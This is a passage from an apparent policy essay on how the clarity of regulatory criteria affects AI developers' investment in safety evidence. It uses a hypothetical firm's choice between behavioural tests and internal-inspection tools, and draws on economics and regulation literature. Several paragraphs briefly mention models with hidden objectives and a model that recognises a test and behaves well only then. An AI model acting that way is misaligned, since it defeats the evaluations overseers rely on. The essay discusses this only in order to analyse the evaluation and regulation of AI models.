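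*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026), a position paper, argues that recent governance frameworks require evidence of properties such as the absence of hidden objectives, while developers rely mainly on tests and red-teaming, which reveal only what a model outputs. It proposes that legal texts limit the weight given to behavioural evidence, and that voluntary access before release cover specific kinds of evidence from inside the model, including linear probes and activation patching. A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for a particular piece of information in the model's internal activity. In activation patching, researchers copy internal activity from one run of the model into another to see what changes.

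Under the proposal, Ashdown could expect its inspection method to have a better chance of acceptance, because the law would name probes as acceptable evidence. The battery would also be worth less, because the law would limit the weight of tests. If the battery's value were 12 instead of 18, a developer that had to decide now would choose inspection even at a 50% chance of acceptance.

DSIT's research is consistent with this account but does not confirm it. Among British firms, 94% were familiar with performance testing but only 35% with red-teaming, which is common among leading AI developers. Familiarity might depend on what regulators accept, but it might equally depend on cost or how long a technique has existed. Respondents were business leaders across seven industries, and most would never have to decide whether to fund research on a model's internals.

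Even a scheme designed to reward better evidence can favour the kinds developers already produce. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) proposes independent certification that buyers, investors and regulators could use before governments settle their rules. It says leading developers already produce much of the relevant evidence, and that the task is to standardise and verify it rather than build new tools. The lowest tier would rely on evidence many responsible organisations already have, while higher tiers would require stronger evidence of outcomes. Ashdown would have a reason to build its inspection tools only if a higher tier gave credit for them.

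The developer may still be right to prefer tests. If officials doubt inspection because nobody has shown that it reliably catches concealed behaviour, a low chance of acceptance is useful information about the method. The argument is strongest when the method is sound and officials would refuse it only because it is unfamiliar.

### Paying for the precedent

Besides building the tools, the first developer to submit inspection results would probably have to explain the method to officials, answer their objections and run extra studies to satisfy them. *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (Stern, 2014) describes the general problem that early innovators may pay large fixed costs to establish a regulatory precedent, and later entrants then benefit without paying.

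The earlier figures show how this could stop everyone from investing. Suppose Ashdown has one rival and the regulator never publishes criteria, but both firms can see its decisions. If Ashdown submits inspection results now, it can expect 2.5. The rival can wait a year and build its own version only if the regulator has accepted Ashdown's. The rival can then expect 6.8, the same as Ashdown would have expected from waiting for published criteria. Each firm would therefore rather wait for the other to submit first.

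Suppose that teaching the regulator costs the first applicant an extra 3. Ashdown would lose 0.5 on average by applying first, and so would its rival. Neither applies, although together they would have gained 6.3. Published criteria would solve the problem, because neither firm would need the other's application to find out what the regulator will accept.

Stern found that pioneers in medical devices spent longer in review than the first firm to follow them, and that financially constrained firms were less likely to be pioneers. Earlier research on drugs had found a small advantage for the first entrant, so free riding does not always outweigh the benefits of going first. A patent or an early lead in the market may make up for the expense of setting the precedent.

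There is less direct evidence on AI. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* lists positive externalities, meaning benefits to people who did not pay for them, as one of four barriers in that market. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare the safety investment that firms choose individually with the level that would be best for the industry, and finds a collective-action problem in which firms' individual choices can leave the industry worse off. The model covers safety investment in general and does not test whether firms avoid setting precedents.

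Free riding also requires that rivals can see the precedent. If a regulator keeps its decisions private, as the EU's AI Office may, Ashdown would keep its advantage, but a rival with the same idea might have to teach the same officials again.

A government can also pay for part of the pioneer's work. The British roadmap announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with the first round due to open in spring 2026. In the example, a grant of 1 would be enough to make Ashdown go first, even if the criteria stayed the same. This suggests that free riding is as much an argument for subsidies as for clearer criteria.

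### How the approval bar shapes the evidence

Acceptance criteria also determine how much evidence is enough. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models how this affects a firm's research. Its main application is drug approval, but the model fits any sponsor that must pay for research to persuade someone else to approve its product.

In the model, the product is either good or bad, and neither the sponsor nor the regulator knows which. The sponsor buys evidence bit by bit, and both see the results. At any moment the sponsor can buy more evidence, apply for approval or give up. The sponsor gains the same amount from approval either way, while the regulator gains if the product is good and loses if it is bad.

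If approving an unsafe model did four times as much harm as approving a safe one did good, a regulator that had to decide immediately would approve a model when it was more than 80% confident that the model was safe, and refuse when it was less confident. At 80%, the expected benefit (0.8 × 1) equals the expected harm (0.2 × 4).

The sponsor does best to continue research until its confidence either reaches the regulator's bar or falls so low that more research would cost more than the remaining chance of approval is worth. Henry and Ottaviani prove that when the regulator raises the bar, the sponsor gives up sooner. For example, Ashdown might start at 60% confidence and be willing to continue down to 40% if the bar were 90%, but stop at 50% if the bar were 97%. A stricter bar therefore produces more evidence about products that look good and less about doubtful ones, some of which would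 have recovered from poor early results.

The bar also depends on whether the regulator can commit to it in advance. Suppose it cannot, and Ashdown applies with confidence at exactly 80%. Approval at that point is worth nothing to the regulator on average, and Ashdown pays for the research, so the regulator loses nothing by asking for more evidence and does so. Ashdown expects this and gives up sooner when its results are disappointing.

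A regulator that can commit to an approval standard in advance does better by promising a lower one than it would otherwise insist on. It accepts a little less certainty about the products it approves, and sponsors keep testing doubtful products for longer. Henry and Ottaviani show that both the regulator and the sponsors gain. They suggest that American drug regulation after 1962 resembles this arrangement, because the regulator gained the power to set standards for each stage of testing.

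This is the most rigorous support for setting criteria in advance, but its scope is narrow. In the model, the sponsor correctly predicts what the regulator will demand, even without a promise. The harm comes from the regulator's freedom to ask for more once the sponsor has paid for the research. Clear guidance might therefore leave the problem in place if officials could revise it at will. Their promise has to bind them after the sponsor has paid, when they would most like to break it.

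Other results in the paper complicate the case for clarity. Henry and Ottaviani find that when research is expensive enough, society does better if the regulator has even less power and the sponsor can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request. They also show that a regulator that counts the sponsor's research costs as a loss to society may want to set the bar so high that nobody researches an unpromising product. A clear criterion can therefore stop investment that society is better off without.

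The model also includes only one kind of evidence, so it doesn't cover Ashdown's choice between testing and inspection. If a regulator committed to a standard that only test results could meet, Ashdown might keep testing for longer and never build the inspection tools.

### When a developer would invest anyway

All of these arguments weaken if Ashdown can recover its money. The researchers who build the inspection tools could move to other projects, and some of the software might be useful elsewhere. In the original example, Ashdown would stop waiting if it could recover about 8.6 of its 10 after a refusal. That much would be hard to recover from specialised work, although the required amount falls to 5 if methods become outdated quickly enough to justify a 50% discount rate.

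The method may also be valuable without the regulator's approval. DSIT found that most firms that use AI assurance want to reduce risks to their reputation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that credible outside audits can reassure investors and the businesses that deploy AI. Because standards of care are unsettled, these businesses could later be found negligent, and an audit can help them show in advance that they took reasonable care. Ashdown might also want to know whether its model is concealing something. Together, these benefits could easily reach 8.6.

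They would have to reach 11 before Ashdown chose inspection over the battery, because the battery offers a guaranteed gain of 8. Outside uses can therefore end the waiting but leave the preference for familiar methods in place. Buyers may also trust a test score more than an inspection because they understand the score better.

Sometimes a developer has no time to wait. Pindyck notes that a firm may need to invest quickly to keep out a competitor, and that waiting is worth less as delay becomes more costly. Ashdown expects to submit its model in about a year, and the inspection tools would take a year to build, so it must start now or do without them for this model. The relevant threshold is therefore 40% rather than 88%. Ashdown could wait and build the tools for a later model, but missing a release is expensive if developers release models often and each release earns a lot.

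A small trial could be better than waiting or committing the full amount. Suppose Ashdown could spend 1 of its 10 on a pilot, show the results to the regulator and get a reliable answer immediately. It would spend the other 9 only if the answer was yes. Its expected gain would be 0.5 × (25 − 9) − 1 = 7, slightly more than it would get by waiting a year. Bernanke notes that investment can become more attractive under uncertainty if the firm learns by investing. But the regulator has to be willing to answer, which is easier to imagine under the EU's code of practice than under the American order.

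Early investment can also influence the criteria. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* argues that progress on safety today can establish best practices, which regulators and courts may later treat as the standard of "reasonable care". If a developer waits, its rivals' methods may become the standard. If investing now raised its chance of acceptance from 50% to more than 67%, Ashdown would do better to invest than to wait. The largest developers are most likely to have this influence. A small company has less reason to think that a regulator will adopt its method, so vague criteria probably deter it more.

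A safe harbour could reduce the dependence on a single regulator. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that choose to meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Several bodies could compete, each with its own technical standards. If two of them judged Ashdown's method independently and each had a 50% chance of accepting it, there would be a 75% chance that at least one did. Investing now would then be worth about 8.8, more than the battery. But a developer with a poor method would also benefit from a second chance, and Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom".

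## The case for principles over fixed criteria

A regulator could remove all of Ashdown's doubt by publishing a standard that names the familiar test battery and the score a model must reach. Ashdown would then have no reason to wait for criteria or to let a rival go first. But the standard would also reduce the inspection method's chance of acceptance from even to zero, so Ashdown would have no reason to build its inspection tools unless they were worth the money for other purposes.

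Clear criteria encourage developers to invest in the methods the criteria allow, and officials can only write criteria around methods they already know about. A principle, such as a requirement to show "adequate" safety by any sound method, makes it harder to predict what regulators will accept, but it gives new methods some chance of acceptance.

### How fixed criteria can hold methods back

Economists have mostly studied this effect in technical standards, such as those for mobile phones or quality management. Blind (2022), in *Standards and innovation*, explains that once a standard promotes one technology, unfamiliar alternatives may no longer be worth the investment, because few customers will want them. Firms still innovate, but they tend to improve what the standard already covers. In Ashdown's case, that might mean a faster or broader test battery. Blind cites research that found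 less radical innovation in industries with one dominant design than in those where designs still competed. He wrote the review for ISO, an international standards body that would have little reason to exaggerate this drawback.

Standards can also outlast their usefulness. Foucart and Li, in *Role of Technology Standards in Product Innovation*, describe a trade-off in which a standard helps a technology spread but can keep it in use for too long by discouraging investment in its successor. A criterion for AI models could become outdated quickly, and the EU's delays in producing harmonised standards suggest that replacing it would be slow.

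Firms can also aim at the criterion instead of its purpose. In *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008), the law professor Julia Black imagines a rule that brokers must execute all orders of under 10,000 securities within one business day. The rule is meant to ensure that customers are treated fairly, but a broker could avoid it by combining small orders into large ones. Some customers would also get a better deal if the broker took longer. Similarly, a developer could train its model on tasks that resemble the test battery until it passed, without making it safer in any other setting. Banks can choose risk models that make their results look better, and an AI model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

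A principle lets officials act when a firm does something no rule-writer foresaw. Black describes how Citigroup traders in London used a computer program to sell €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. No rule forbade this, but Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) fined the bank £4 million and made it give up £9.96 million in profits for breaking two broad principles about care and risk management. If an AI regulator had this power, a developer could not assume that a passing score would protect it, so it would have a reason to pay for methods that find problems the test battery misses.

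### When a detailed rule is worth writing

The choice also depends on how often officials will use the rule. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compares "rules", which are laws whose content officials settle before people act, with "standards", whose content they settle afterwards. In his terms, a prescriptive standard is a rule and a principles-based rule is a standard.

Someone has to study roads, cars and accidents before setting a sensible speed limit. If the law requires only a reasonable speed, nobody has to do this work until a case comes up, but some of it then has to be repeated for each case. Detailed rules are therefore more worthwhile when there will be many similar cases.

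Suppose that writing a detailed criterion for AI models costs 100 and judging one model under a broad principle costs 5. If checking a model against the criterion costs nothing, the criterion recovers its cost only after 20 models. If each check costs 1, the criterion saves 4 per model and recovers its cost only after 25.

Few companies develop frontier models, so reaching 20 cases could take a while. If five companies each submitted two models a year, the criterion would have to last two years to break even. If a new type of model made it obsolete after one year, the regulator would have spent 100 to save 50. Officials who decide later also know more, because they can examine the actual model. On these figures, principles suit frontier models, while detailed rules suit products like hiring software, where officials may face thousands of similar cases. The EU makes roughly this division between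 high-risk systems and the largest general-purpose models.

However, the answer depends on how many models are submitted and whether developers' costs are counted. If the dozen or so companies with safety frameworks each submitted two models a year, the criterion would recover its cost in ten months. Developers also bear costs under a broad principle, because each has to work out what the principle requires. If a developer spent 10 per model on lawyers, consultants and extra evidence, each case would cost 15 in total, and the criterion would break even at the seventh case.

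These sums leave out the effect on new methods. A detailed criterion may prevent developers from building better methods, and a vague one may prevent them from building any unfamiliar ones. Either loss could be much larger than the cost of writing rules and deciding cases.

### Black's conditions for principles

When Black published her account in 2008, the FSA had recently announced a move towards "more principles-based" regulation. It had eleven broad principles for firms, such as treating customers fairly, but its handbook of rules still ran to several thousand pages.

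Black argues that the wording of the rules is only part of principles-based regulation. A regulator can have principles on paper but apply them like detailed rules. It can also adopt the practice without the wording, as in British Columbia, where a new securities law based on principles never came into force but the regulator changed how it supervised firms anyway. What Black calls "full" principles-based regulation needs both the wording and the practice, in which officials discuss with firms what a principle means, concentrate on outcomes, and negotiate before they punish.

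She also disputes that precise rules are always more certain. Beyond some point, extra detail creates gaps and contradictions, so a firm may be less sure how the rules apply to it. Certainty depends on whether the regulator, the firm and any court understand the rule in the same way. Under the FSA's programme on treating customers fairly, firms designed their own systems, while officials examined every stage from product design to complaints and published examples of good and bad practice. Ashdown might be able to predict a similar regulator's decisions quite well, even if the law said only "adequate".

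Black sets demanding conditions for principles to work. The regulator and firms must trust each other and stay in close contact. Firms must want to do more than the minimum. The regulator must explain its goals clearly and enforce them predictably. People must also not be too quick to sue, particularly in the United States. She thinks trust matters most, and that principles can help build it but cannot work unless some already exists.

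The condition that firms want to exceed the minimum weakens the argument about investment, because such firms would probably spend money on better methods under many kinds of rule. The hard question is how to influence the others. The condition of predictable enforcement also seems far from being met in the United States after the June directive against Anthropic, and the EU's AI Office has little enforcement record so far from which developers could predict its decisions.

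Without these conditions, principles may produce the caution that their supporters hope to avoid. Black notes that firms unsure what enforcers will accept can become quite conservative, as though they were bound by detailed rules. Consultants may add to this by selling everyone similar compliance systems. She thought this was probably happening under the FSA's programme, although nobody had yet studied firms' responses in detail. Ashdown's preference for the test battery shows the same behaviour.

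Officials can also settle on precise requirements without writing them down. The rules of the London Stock Exchange's junior market did not specify what proportion of its shares a company had to offer to the public, but the exchange used a rule of thumb of at least 10%. Black says people in that market knew about it, but a newcomer to a less close-knit industry might not know about such an unwritten rule.

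This gives an advantage to large firms that talk to officials regularly, such as those that American officials briefed on the unpublished federal framework. A large company can also afford more staff to interpret a vague rule, and Black reports anecdotal evidence of an "arms race" between financial institutions buying expensive compliance systems. But detailed criteria can also burden small firms, because, as Blind points out, finding and applying the relevant standards can take money they would otherwise spend on innovation. A small developer might prefer a principle to a long list of required tests, but prefer a short, cheap list to either.

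The financial crisis weakened the political case for principles. *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* (Black, 2010) says that their reputation had taken "a severe battering", but that detailed rules had not done much better. A regulator that lacks the will or political support to act against firms can fail under either system.

### Evidence from innovation surveys

The evidence from firms is mixed. In *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets*, Blind, Petersen and Riillo (2017) used German companies' responses to the Community Innovation Survey and found that the effects of formal standards and government regulation on innovation efficiency depended on how uncertain the market was. Innovation efficiency is roughly how much innovation a firm gets for what it puts in.

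| | Low market uncertainty | High market uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Formal standards | Lower innovation efficiency | Higher innovation efficiency |
| Regulation | Higher innovation efficiency | Lower innovation efficiency |

The study's explanation draws on information asymmetry, since firms may know much more than officials about a new technology, and on regulatory capture, in which firms bend the rules to suit themselves.

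AI is an uncertain market, so the result seems to favour formal standards and count against the fear that they stifle innovation. But it is little guide to how detailed criteria should be, because a formal standard can be very specific and a regulation very broad. The main difference is that standards bodies write standards by consensus, usually for voluntary use, while governments write regulations and make them compulsory. Firms may ignore a voluntary standard, so it leaves more room for new methods than a compulsory test does. Market uncertainty is also different from uncertainty about what a regulator will accept.

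Efficiency also does not show what kind of innovation firms pursue, since a company could get more from each euro by working only on familiar methods. *Standards and Innovation* (Abdul-Rahman and Ozusaglam, 2025), an evidence review for the British innovation agency, concludes that standards support gradual improvement but can limit radical innovation. The review is inconsistent about uncertain markets. Its main text follows the German study in saying that standards help there, but according to its summary, they may restrict radical innovation and efficiency in volatile markets.

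A comparison of countries suggests that a standard's geographic reach matters for innovation. Blind and Münch (2024), in *The interplay between innovation, standards and regulation in a globalising economy*, studied 26 high-income countries from 1998 to 2018. Countries with more international standards tended to have more research spending and patents, while those with more national standards tended to have fewer patents. Deregulation was not associated with higher research spending. Ashdown would gain more from acceptance in several countries than in one, because it could spread the cost of its tools over more sales. However, these findings are correlations across whole economies, and Blind writes in a review that the field still needs to move from correlation to causation.

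### Leaky buildings in New Zealand

New Zealand tried loose criteria on a large scale. To encourage innovation, the government used the Building Act 1991 to replace building rules that prescribed materials and methods with a code that stated how buildings should perform. According to *Best Practice Regulation* (Mumford, 2011), this was an unusually pure version of the approach, since other countries kept more of their prescriptive rules.

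Builders could comply in two ways. They could follow an "acceptable solution", which was one of the old prescriptive standards, and the law would treat the building as compliant. Or they could propose an "alternative solution", and the local authority would decide whether there were reasonable grounds to believe it met the code. The code's requirements were sometimes quite general, so this decision depended heavily on the authority's judgement.

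Mediterranean-style houses became popular in the mid-1990s. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* describes homes with no eaves and a continuous outer cladding over timber frames, often with no cavity to let water drain. From 1995 the timber was often untreated. Wind drove rain into cracks and joints, the water could not get out, and the frames rotted.

PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated in 2009 that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes had this sort of problem, with a consensus figure of 42,000 homes at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion. A 2019 book by Peter Dyer, cited by the NZ Herald, put the damage at no less than 174,000 homes and $47 billion. Zuccollo and Hensen write in *Weathertight buildings* (2012) that many people see the episode as a canonical example of how not to implement performance-based regulation.

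It is less clear how much of the damage the loose criteria caused. Layton points out that $11.3 billion is the cost of the repairs, not the net cost of the reform. Converting it to 1991 prices roughly halves it, and a proper estimate would subtract the damage that would have happened under the old rules and count the benefits of the new ones. He thinks the reform could conceivably have done more good than harm. A New Zealand government case study, MBIE's *Weathertight homes*, calls the failure a "perfect storm" with several causes, including the change of regime.

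An article in the trade magazine Building Today defends the code on the grounds that no leaky building complied with it. If so, the fault lay with the people checking compliance rather than with the requirement. The article adds that the original acceptable solution for exterior walls covered three types of cladding only nominally and did not effectively cover windows. Designers of more complex houses therefore had to use the alternative route, which depended on expert judgement.

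Nobody was clearly responsible for noticing that this judgement was failing. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* attributes the problem to weak feedback from the local authorities that applied the code, and to unclear responsibility for identifying and analysing failures. Layton reports that a 2009 government review found similar confusion among designers and builders. Many designers thought that meeting the code was the builder's job, and many builders thought it was the authority's.

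New Zealand's builders still tried new house designs under loose criteria, but too few people invested in finding out whether the new walls kept water out. An AI regulator that allows any method a developer can defend could have the same problem. It would need staff who can tell a reliable inspection of a model from one that only looks impressive, and a way to learn from its mistakes before repeating them many times.

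### Combining principles with fixed criteria

Black and Mumford both favour combining broad aims with specific guidance. Black recommends tiers, with detailed rules supporting the principles where firms need them. The FSA, for instance, could "confirm" guidance written by an industry body. A firm that followed the guidance could use it as a "shield" against enforcement, but the FSA promised not to use it as a "sword" against firms that did something else. This was close to an optional safe harbour but lacked that formal status.

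The effect on Ashdown would depend on which methods the safe harbour covered. If it covered only the test battery, Ashdown would be free to innovate but would have little reason to, because the battery would still be the safer investment. The regulator could instead limit the safe harbour to less capable models, so that developers of the most capable ones had to offer stronger evidence. It would have to set the limit carefully, because New Zealand's experience suggests that a narrow safe harbour can leave officials with too many difficult cases to judge well.

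Regulators could also put an expiry date on detailed criteria. Mumford describes regulatory regimes as experiments and wants officials to reassess their decisions at regular intervals and whenever new information appears. An expiry date would make that reassessment harder to postpone. It would also let developers rely on the criteria for a fixed period, provided that the regulator could not change them early.

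The period must be long enough for the developer to recover its money. Suppose that Ashdown's inspection method, if accepted, would earn 5 a year for five years, for a total value of 25. Ignoring interest, Ashdown needs two years of acceptance to recover the 10 it spends. A one-year criterion would deter it even if acceptance were certain. The regulator's criterion also had to last two years in the example with five developers, and models may change faster than that. As the expiry date approached, developers would again have a reason to wait for the next version. The regulator could reduce this problem by announcing changes early and continuing to accept evidence from work that began under the old criteria.

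Regulators could also keep a broad principle and publish the reasons for each decision. Mumford lists the duty to justify decisions as a mark of good regulation. If the EU's AI Office accepted Ashdown's inspection results and explained why, a small developer could estimate its chances without knowing anyone in the office. Later cases would probably also be cheaper to decide. In the earlier example, if the first case cost 5 and each later one cost 2, a detailed criterion costing 100 would not pay for itself until the 49th case.

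Published reasons are useful only if officials follow them. Black observes that regulators do not necessarily feel bound by precedent and may decide each case on its merits. More communication also does not always make expectations clearer. The FSA explained its programme on treating customers fairly through so many speeches and documents that compliance staff worried about missing something.

Publishing the regulator's reasons would also make free riding easier. The regulator could wait a year before publishing them, which would give Ashdown a head start but leave other developers uncertain for longer. Or it could publish immediately and pay part of the first applicant's costs.

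## The case that clarity is not the main constraint

According to the third position, investment depends mainly on whether a law requires safety, what failure costs, and whether anyone will pay more for a safer product. These matter more than how clearly the criteria are worded. Ashdown would need neither the test battery nor the inspection tools if no regulator asked for safety evidence and an unsafe model cost it nothing.

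The cost of failure can vary widely between developers. The EU's maximum fine for general-purpose models is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a developer could build inspection tools for €10 million. If its turnover were €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, and the tools would pay for themselves if they cut the chance of that fine by 3.3 percentage points. If its turnover were €100 million, the maximum fine would be €15 million, and the tools would have to cut the chance by 67 points. The smaller developer would therefore have much less reason to invest, even though both face the same criteria.

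### How a vague standard can increase effort

A firm that knows exactly what a standard requires gains nothing by exceeding it. Under a vague standard, it can never be sure that it has done enough, so extra care reduces its chance of a penalty. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) is the usual reference for this argument. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, gives the mathematics.

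A vague standard can affect a firm's incentive to take care in two opposing ways. A careless firm may escape punishment, which weakens the incentive, but each additional precaution also makes punishment less likely, which strengthens it. Either effect can be larger.

Suppose a firm must decide how much to spend on safety before it knows how much the regulator will require. Its best guess is 10, and the possible requirements follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around that figure. If the firm falls short, it pays a penalty of 20. It therefore chooses its spending, *x*, to minimise

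*x* + 20 × (the chance that the requirement is above *x*).

The standard deviation, which measures how widely the possible requirements are spread, represents vagueness. If the standard deviation is 1, a firm that spends 10 has a 50% chance of paying the penalty. Spending about 12 cuts that chance to 2%, and any further spending would cost more than it saved. If the standard deviation is 5, the firm spends about 14.8 and still has a 17% chance of a penalty.

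If the standard deviation is 10, the firm spends nothing, because the possible requirements are so spread out that one more unit of spending never reduces the expected penalty by more than 0.8. The firm also has about a 16% chance of passing without any effort, because part of the bell curve lies below zero. A sufficiently erratic regulator might sometimes approve a firm that had done nothing, so this is less artificial than it sounds.

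Effort stops abruptly once the standard becomes too vague. The firm still spends about 14.5 when the standard deviation is 6, but gives up altogether just above that point. Moderate vagueness can therefore raise effort, but the level of vagueness that ends it depends on the penalty.

| Penalty | Requirement known to be 10 | Standard deviation of 1 | Standard deviation of 5 | Standard deviation of 10 |
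|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 0 |
| 40 | 10 | 12.4 | 17.6 | 19.7 |

With a penalty of 8, the firm spends nothing even if the requirement is perfectly clear, because paying the penalty is cheaper than complying. With a penalty of 40, it spends the most under the vaguest standard. Weak enforcement has the same effect as a small penalty. If the regulator catches only 40% of the firms that fall short, a penalty of 20 has an expected cost of 8.

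### When vagueness reduces effort

The result also depends on the form of the penalty. In the example, a firm that narrowly misses the requirement pays as much as one that ignores it, so firms have a strong reason to leave a safety margin. If the firm instead paid 1.5 for every unit by which it fell short, it would spend 10 if it knew the requirement, 9.6 if the standard deviation were 1, and 7.8 if the standard deviation were 5. Calfee and Craswell show that when careless firms pay only for the additional harm their carelessness causes, uncertainty about the standard always leads to too little care.

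They also find that, under a rule that makes a careless firm pay for the whole accident, firms are most likely to take too little care when the ideal is to reduce the risk of an accident almost to zero. Part of the reward for extra care is a better chance of escaping liability for accidents that would have happened anyway, and that part is small when such accidents are very rare. An AI regulator trying to prevent rare catastrophes could easily be in this position, so it should not count on vagueness to make developers cautious.

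However, Calfee and Craswell find that a risk-averse firm has an even stronger reason to exceed the expected standard. They treat this as a potential problem because precautions can cost more than the harm they prevent. In the example, a firm that spends 14.8 when 10 would be best for society wastes 4.8. They suggest correcting excessive or insufficient care by changing the penalty or the standard, though a regulator would need to know which problem it had.

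Vagueness may also help when safety costs some firms less than others. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty*, point out that a single clear standard makes many firms stop at the same level of care, including some that could cheaply do more. Suppose a second firm can buy safety at half the price. If both firms knew that the requirement was 10, both would stop there. If the requirement were instead uncertain, with a standard deviation of 5 and a penalty of 20, the first firm would choose 14.8 and the second 17.6. A well-funded developer might similarly do more than a small one under the same vague duty.

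### Why firms still ask for clarity

Firms can have reason to complain about vagueness even when it increases their spending on safety, because it also raises their total costs. In the example, the firm responds to vagueness by spending more on safety, and its total expected cost, including penalties, rises from 10 when it knows the requirement to 12.5 with a standard deviation of 1 and 18.2 with a standard deviation of 5.

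*Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), by Baker and Raskolnikov, generalises this point. When larger violations are more likely to attract enforcement or bring higher penalties, greater uncertainty makes firms worse off. Firms may respond by taking slightly more or slightly less care, but this does little to offset the increased chance that the regulator will disapprove. Baker and Raskolnikov therefore expect large, well-advised companies to lobby for clear rules, and even to accept less favourable ones to get that clarity.

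Survey answers that call unclear rules a barrier may therefore reflect a real burden without showing that companies invest less. Companies may also have other reasons to ask for clarity. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, argues that calls for legal certainty are rarely neutral and are often "window dressing" for disputes about who gains and who loses. For instance, a developer that already runs the standard test battery would benefit from a clear rule that named that battery and excluded its rivals' methods.

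Uncertainty can even benefit a firm that needs a cautious regulator's approval before it acts. Suppose officials approve a model only if its evidence exceeds their requirement by a wide margin, and Ashdown's evidence is slightly too weak. Officials would always refuse Ashdown under a fixed requirement, but if the requirement varied, they might sometimes approve it and would otherwise refuse it as before. This counts only the benefit to Ashdown, though, and a developer that hopes for a lenient reading may have less reason to improve its evidence.

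None of this makes unpredictable regulation desirable. Muchmore prefers a consistent, moderate level of uncertainty to large swings between certainty and uncertainty. The June directive against Anthropic was closer to a swing, because a voluntary system suddenly became compulsory. A developer that expects such changes may decide that its precautions will have little influence on officials.

### Who pays for a safer model

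A developer may invest in safety without a duty to do so if its customers will pay for a safer model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models a company that provides a language model to several competing businesses. For example, travel agencies might use the model as a chatbot and lose customers if it gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model, then negotiates its fees. Each agency can then add its own safety training before the agencies compete for customers. Accidents cost the agencies money but not the provider. The provider still has a reason to invest, because it can charge the agencies more for a safer model.

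In the model, safety means the amount of data used for safety training, and accidents become rarer as that amount grows. Unless the provider has already done more, each agency adds data until the total reaches

(*βbA* / *λ*)^(1/(1+*β*)).

Here *b* is the accident cost that more data could remove, *λ* is the price of data, *A* is how strongly an agency's profit responds to its costs, and *β* is how quickly extra data reduces accidents. If *β* is 1, an agency doubles its safety data when accidents become four times as costly or data costs a quarter as much. A government can therefore get the same increase from higher fines as from subsidies, but fines reduce profits and subsidies cost public money.

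Competition between the agencies tends to raise their investment above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can win business from its rivals. The provider, by contrast, may invest too little, because its safety work benefits every agency but it recovers only part of that benefit in fees.

In the model, a minimum safety level for the agencies' chatbots changes nothing if the chatbots already meet it and increases investment if they do not. A minimum for the provider may only change who does the work, because agencies that were going to raise the provider's AI model to a higher level anyway will add less themselves. A very strict minimum can push the provider out of the market or lead the agencies to stop using its AI model.

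Making the provider liable for accidents may also raise investment less than expected. If the law transfers some of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees and investment stays the same. If the law creates additional liability, investment usually rises when training can prevent most of the accidents. When training can't prevent most of them, the added costs may shrink the business enough to reduce investment.

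These results concern small, fairly predictable accidents, and the model leaves out catastrophic risk. It assumes that the government enforces its rules perfectly, that more data always means more safety, and that everyone knows the required minimum. We can therefore learn a lot from the model about how much a company spends, but nothing about whether it would choose inspection over tests.

### A clear rule that reduces safety

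Even a perfectly clear requirement can backfire if it applies to the wrong company. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a "generalist" that builds a model and a "specialist" that adapts it for a particular use. The two companies first agree how to share the revenue, then the generalist invests in safety, and finally the specialist adds to it. Safer products earn more, but each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

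In the simplest version, a product with safety level *s* earns revenue of *s*, and adding an amount *a* of safety costs *a*². If the companies share the revenue equally and face no regulation, each adds 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns a profit of about 0.19.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below its current level. The generalist stops investing because it knows the specialist must meet the minimum regardless, and the generalist's profit rises to about 0.25. The specialist then provides all 0.49 units of safety, since its remaining profit of 0.005 is still better than abandoning the product, and the product ends up slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

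A weaker minimum can do more damage. With the same figures, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lets the generalist profit by withdrawing, so a minimum of 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this type of model, some minimum placed only on the specialist will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

Rules for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the final product to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Even without regulation, both companies would have gained if both had invested more, but neither could rely on the other to do it. The rules require both to invest more, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

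*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds no such backfiring, and attributes the difference partly to how the two models treat costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargaining may matter. In the travel agency example, the provider negotiates its fees after investing, so skimping would reduce its earnings, whereas Laufer and colleagues' generalist secures its share of the revenue before investing. A regulator would need to know which arrangement is more common before relying on either result.

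Laufer and colleagues also examine a version in which companies invest in performance as well as safety. In both versions, everyone can measure safety, and the companies know the required minimum in advance. The backfiring result therefore occurs without any vagueness, which makes it useful evidence that clear criteria are not enough. But neither version includes a choice between old and new methods of showing that a product is safe.

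### Insurance for harm that a developer could not pay for

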